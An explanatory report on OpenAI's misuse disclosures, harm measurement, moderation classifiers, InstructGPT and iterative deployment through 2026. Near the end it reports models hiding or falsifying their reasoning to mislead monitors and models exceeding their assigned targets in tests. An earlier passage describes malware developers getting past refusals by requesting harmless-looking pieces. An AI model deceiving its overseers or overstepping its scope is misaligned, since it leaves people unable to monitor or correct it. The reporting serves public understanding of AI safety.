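
Other reports describe further types of misuse. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten cases, including comment spam, apparently from the Philippines, and deceptive employment schemes. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

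These reports partly support what OpenAI said in 2022. Misuse goes well beyond propaganda, and scams have become a regular subject. But the reports also include the dangers OpenAI had prepared for. Influence operations are the largest group in the table, and malware, an early concern about Codex, also appears. The reports can't show which kind of misuse is most common, because OpenAI chooses what to investigate and publish. In October 2025 it described its priorities as abuse by authoritarian governments, cyberattacks, organised crime and scams, and covert influence. Role-played racist fantasies would be unlikely to appear in such a report, however common they were.

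OpenAI has published a few figures on how common some problems are, but they are hard to use. Its October 2025 report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them, but doesn't give the number of either. Later that month, OpenAI released figures on signs of suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users. Adler objected that without earlier figures for comparison, nobody could tell whether things had improved.

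Until recently, most of the influence operations that OpenAI reported achieved very little. OpenAI rates them from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and few had risen above 2. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described Chinese accounts that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reported that OpenAI put this activity in the lowest category. A Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank in Israel also seems to have reached only small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

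On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported two much more successful operations, a Russian one it rated 5 and an Iranian one it rated 4. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, Johnson (2026) calls them the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI has disclosed. The Russian group ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. It also spread fake audio clips, one of which led the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

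The Iranian case complicates OpenAI's revised view about length because it involved full articles, the form of misuse that OpenAI had first feared and later judged probably the lesser danger. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the operation also posted comments in bulk. Its articles often drew few reactions from readers. In February 2026 OpenAI had reported another reason to doubt that length matters most. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to explain much of the difference.

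OpenAI still has the problem that Porr's blog exposed. A "meaningful share" of the activity it investigates could be innocent, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. The malware developers in the October 2025 report were refused openly malicious programs, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI says it now looks for patterns in an account's activity over time instead of judging each exchange separately. That should catch more misuse than a text filter would, but only among people who use OpenAI's models.

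Even then, much of what OpenAI learns depends on what its users type. The Russian group used ChatGPT to write internal reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing, and OpenAI inferred from these that the group controlled the think tank. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the person later used it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

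## What could OpenAI not measure, and what policies did it recommend?

The missing incident counts were part of a wider measurement problem. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that many risks and effects of language models were hard to measure, and therefore hard to monitor, reduce or disclose. It had trouble judging whether a single output was harmful, whether a whole model was safe, and how its models were affecting society.

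Even people struggle to judge a single output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI developed InstructGPT. OpenAI first asked contractors to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. A toxic paragraph can do harm in a chatbot but be useful to someone training a filter for toxic text. The contractors instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a text contained violence. When they ranked answers by quality, they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

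### Testing a whole model

Developers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or prompts. OpenAI used academic benchmarks but found that they often missed the risks it saw in practice. In a footnote, it listed seven faults in these benchmarks. It illustrated some of them itself, and most details in the examples are hypothetical.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | A test checks only whether the model assumes that nurses are women. A model could pass and still write racist abuse. |
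| Too broad | One "toxicity" score covers both a friendly swear word and a death threat. |
| Ignores context | "I will kill you" gets the same score in a crime novel and in a message to a former partner. |
| Doesn't test writing | The model picks the right dose of a medicine from four options, but gets it wrong when writing a leaflet. |
| Unrealistic prompts | The test uses short, tidy sentences, while customers send long prompts full of instructions and examples. |
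| Ignores safety instructions | A developer tells the model not to give medical advice, and the test doesn't check whether it obeys. |
| Misses signs of misuse | A politely worded erotic story passes a toxicity test, although OpenAI had found that erotic content tended to go with misuse. |

OpenAI tested InstructGPT with RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had run on GPT-3, even though the test has at least two of these faults. It gives a single toxicity score, and its prompts are half-sentences from web pages.

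There is good evidence that public datasets differed from real use. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of a sample of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which public datasets favour because these tasks are easy to mark. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, though from different customers.

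### Building a filter for harmful text

OpenAI responded by developing its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It used the classifiers to remove text from the training data of later models, and the toxicity measures to see what difference the removal made. The March post gives no results for the measures or the classifiers. OpenAI described the classifiers that August in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), which explains how it built a system that scores text in all five categories. The system also gives separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

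The system is a small GPT model with a separate output for each score. To train it, the team needed examples of harmful text, which are rare. In one random sample of customer traffic, 3.4% of the texts were undesirable. So the team used the latest version of the classifier to score a large batch of traffic, then had people label some texts picked at random, some that the classifier rated as harmful, and some whose scores were the most uncertain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesirable in some respect. For self-harm, the team initially had so few examples that it used GPT-3 to write some.

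Markov and colleagues scored the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more harmful text with fewer false alarms. On their own public test set, it beat Perspective API, the detector used for RealToxicityPrompts, by 0.80 to 0.69 on hate and 0.74 to 0.52 on violence. Perspective scored higher in four of five categories on comments from Jigsaw, the company that makes it. Each detector did best on text labelled by its makers' definitions, although OpenAI's was also slightly better at finding hate speech in two outside datasets.

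The results on real traffic are more informative. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 on self-harm and 0.42 on hate. After the team added 69,000 artificial examples and 60,000 labelled customer texts, the scores rose to 0.62 and 0.84. This strongly supports OpenAI's complaint about academic data, but outsiders can't check the results because the company kept the customer texts private for legal and privacy reasons.

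An early version of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women" hateful with high confidence. The team wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either groups of people or objects such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would learn that neither the insult nor the group was hateful alone. This helped, but the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier in those languages.

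It also had no category for spam, fraud or political deception. It could detect one of the two surprising kinds of misuse that OpenAI named in March, racist role-play, but would probably miss the other, advertisements for dubious medicines.

### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful text is rare, even an accurate filter can flag more harmless text than harmful text. In March 2021, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. All other figures in the following calculation are assumptions.

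At 100 words per output, GPT-3 would produce 45 million outputs a day. If 0.1% of them, or 45,000, were harmful, a filter that caught 95% of these would flag 42,750 and miss 2,250. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, that would add 449,550 flags. Only about 9% of the roughly 492,000 outputs flagged each day would be harmful.

Catching every harmful output would hardly change that 9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs instead of 1%, about half of its alarms would be correct.

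The assumed 0.1% is too low for all undesirable content together. Markov and colleagues found 3.4% in their random sample, and at that rate about 77% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. But much of that 3.4% was sexual content, and some of the most serious categories were far rarer. They reported that 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats, which would make fewer than 2% of the alarms correct. These rates are also uncertain, because the random sample seems to have contained only about 6,000 texts, so its figure of 0.03% for hateful threats would represent about two texts.

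### Effects on jobs

OpenAI found social effects even harder to measure. It had run several internal studies, but these "often raised more questions than answers", and it did not describe them. It had heard that GPT-3 made people much more productive at copywriting and summarising, and that this had sometimes created or destroyed jobs. It thought the effects on the labour market might already be significant, but it did not know the overall effect. OpenAI could tell from API use that a customer was generating advertisements, but not whether the customer had then dismissed a copywriter.

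With the March post, OpenAI published a research agenda on how Codex might affect programmers' and other jobs, and invited outside researchers to collaborate. Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote the post, later wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) with Sam Manning and Daniel Rock. They estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks done by around 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks done by about 19%. These estimates are based on ratings of job tasks by people and GPT-4, so they don't measure how GPT-3 or Codex had actually affected employment.

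### Release a little, then learn

OpenAI could not measure many risks in advance, so it recommended releasing models gradually and learning from how people used them, an approach it later called iterative deployment. Before a release, its staff run safety tests and try to make the model misbehave. They start with a small group of users, as they did with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and try out risky new uses with a few customers. They monitor use and examine incidents and major releases in detail afterwards. OpenAI also called outside research vital.

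A small first release limits the damage from a mistake and helps the company find common problems, but rare ones may appear only after the model has many users. If 0.017% of prompts contain hateful threats, for example, the first thousand prompts will most likely contain none.

Gradual release helps with unclear policies, which OpenAI admitted had slowed its response to misuse, because a company can rewrite a policy in a week. OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training data poorly. Gradual release helps much less with that problem, because the model has already learned from the data by the time it is released. OpenAI filtered the data for later models more heavily, but warned that filtering can introduce biases and that labelling toxic text can harm the people who do it. In a later safety update, OpenAI said it was using GPT-4 for some moderation decisions, which reduced how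 much abusive material its moderators saw.

OpenAI believed that its approach had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but offered no comparison to support this. It wrote that different models might need more or less study before release, and that it could be valuable for developers to try different methods.

### Does safety work make models more useful?

In the March post, OpenAI also says, more optimistically, that safety research can make a model more valuable to customers. Its main example is InstructGPT, which it says it built to make progress on long-term alignment, not for commercial reasons. Developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3.

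To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scores highly.

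Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final version of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that went into GPT-3. When a task required the model to use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

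These are impressive gains in usefulness, and inventing fewer facts also improves safety. The other safety results are much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased on the two tests the researchers used.

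That pattern makes sense because the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm during training. A model that follows instructions better is safer with well-meaning users, but it is also more useful to spammers. The preference results show that customers value instruction-following, which is only part of safety.

OpenAI itself gave two counterexamples. More powerful systems often take longer to test and align, which delays profits. Fully automated copywriting could benefit the people selling the copy but harm everyone who has to search through it for reliable information. The InstructGPT comparisons couldn't detect the second problem because the contractors judged answers one prompt at a time.

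### A joint statement with competitors

On 2 June 2022, three months after the post, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations for companies that provide language models. According to OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), providers should ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, enforce the ban, test their models, document known weaknesses and publish what they learn about misuse. They should also consult people from varied backgrounds and treat workers well, for instance by letting labellers opt out of a task.

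Much of this advice came from OpenAI's own practice. The suggested means of enforcement include rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications, all of which OpenAI already used. The companies hoped the principles would be useful however a provider released its model, including as open source, but a provider can't limit or monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

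The joint statement leaves out some of the more distinctive parts of the March post, including starting with a small group of users, running pilots, reviewing incidents afterwards and studying the effects on jobs. It also sets no numerical standards and names nobody to check compliance, so a company could endorse it without changing much. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all gave supportive quotes. Percy Liang of Stanford praised the statement as a first step, but wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society, and said that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

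### Vetted users in 2026

OpenAI still holds that it can learn from releasing its models. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts iterative deployment with the outsized caution it says the company took with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, the first-listed author of the March 2022 post, had by then left OpenAI, and he accused it of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). GPT-2's staged release does look like an early version of iterative deployment.

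OpenAI now uses iterative deployment for models that can find and exploit flaws in software, and lists it as one of three principles in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). On 14 April 2026, the company announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. Attackers could use the same abilities, so OpenAI first gave access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

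In 2020, OpenAI mostly judged what a developer planned to build. For GPT-5.4-Cyber, it relies more on who the user is, and it wants to automate the identity checks over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." But OpenAI still writes the criteria, and it may restrict customers whose data it doesn't keep, because it can't see what they are doing.

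The risks have grown a lot since GPT-3. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a handful of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers had used it to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access to the other customers in its most trusted tier within weeks, whereas it had kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for 17 months.

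OpenAI no longer always chooses a model's first users alone. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

A more serious challenge comes from models that nobody outside the company has used. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are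 anonymous and the tests are not public, so the report is better evidence of what staff fear than of what the models can do.

If the fears are right, they undermine iterative deployment in two ways. A company can't learn from users of a model it is afraid to release. Monitoring is also less informative if the model can mislead the people watching it. Mills's sources said the most advanced models had begun to do this by hiding their reasoning or writing a false version of it.

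Keeping a model private doesn't solve this. Unreleased models were behind the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This matches OpenAI's 2022 recommendation to turn incidents into better tests, except that this incident happened before release.

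OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, proposing industry-wide limits on AI development. The limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity without releasing a model, but it reflects the model's ability, not the harm it does.
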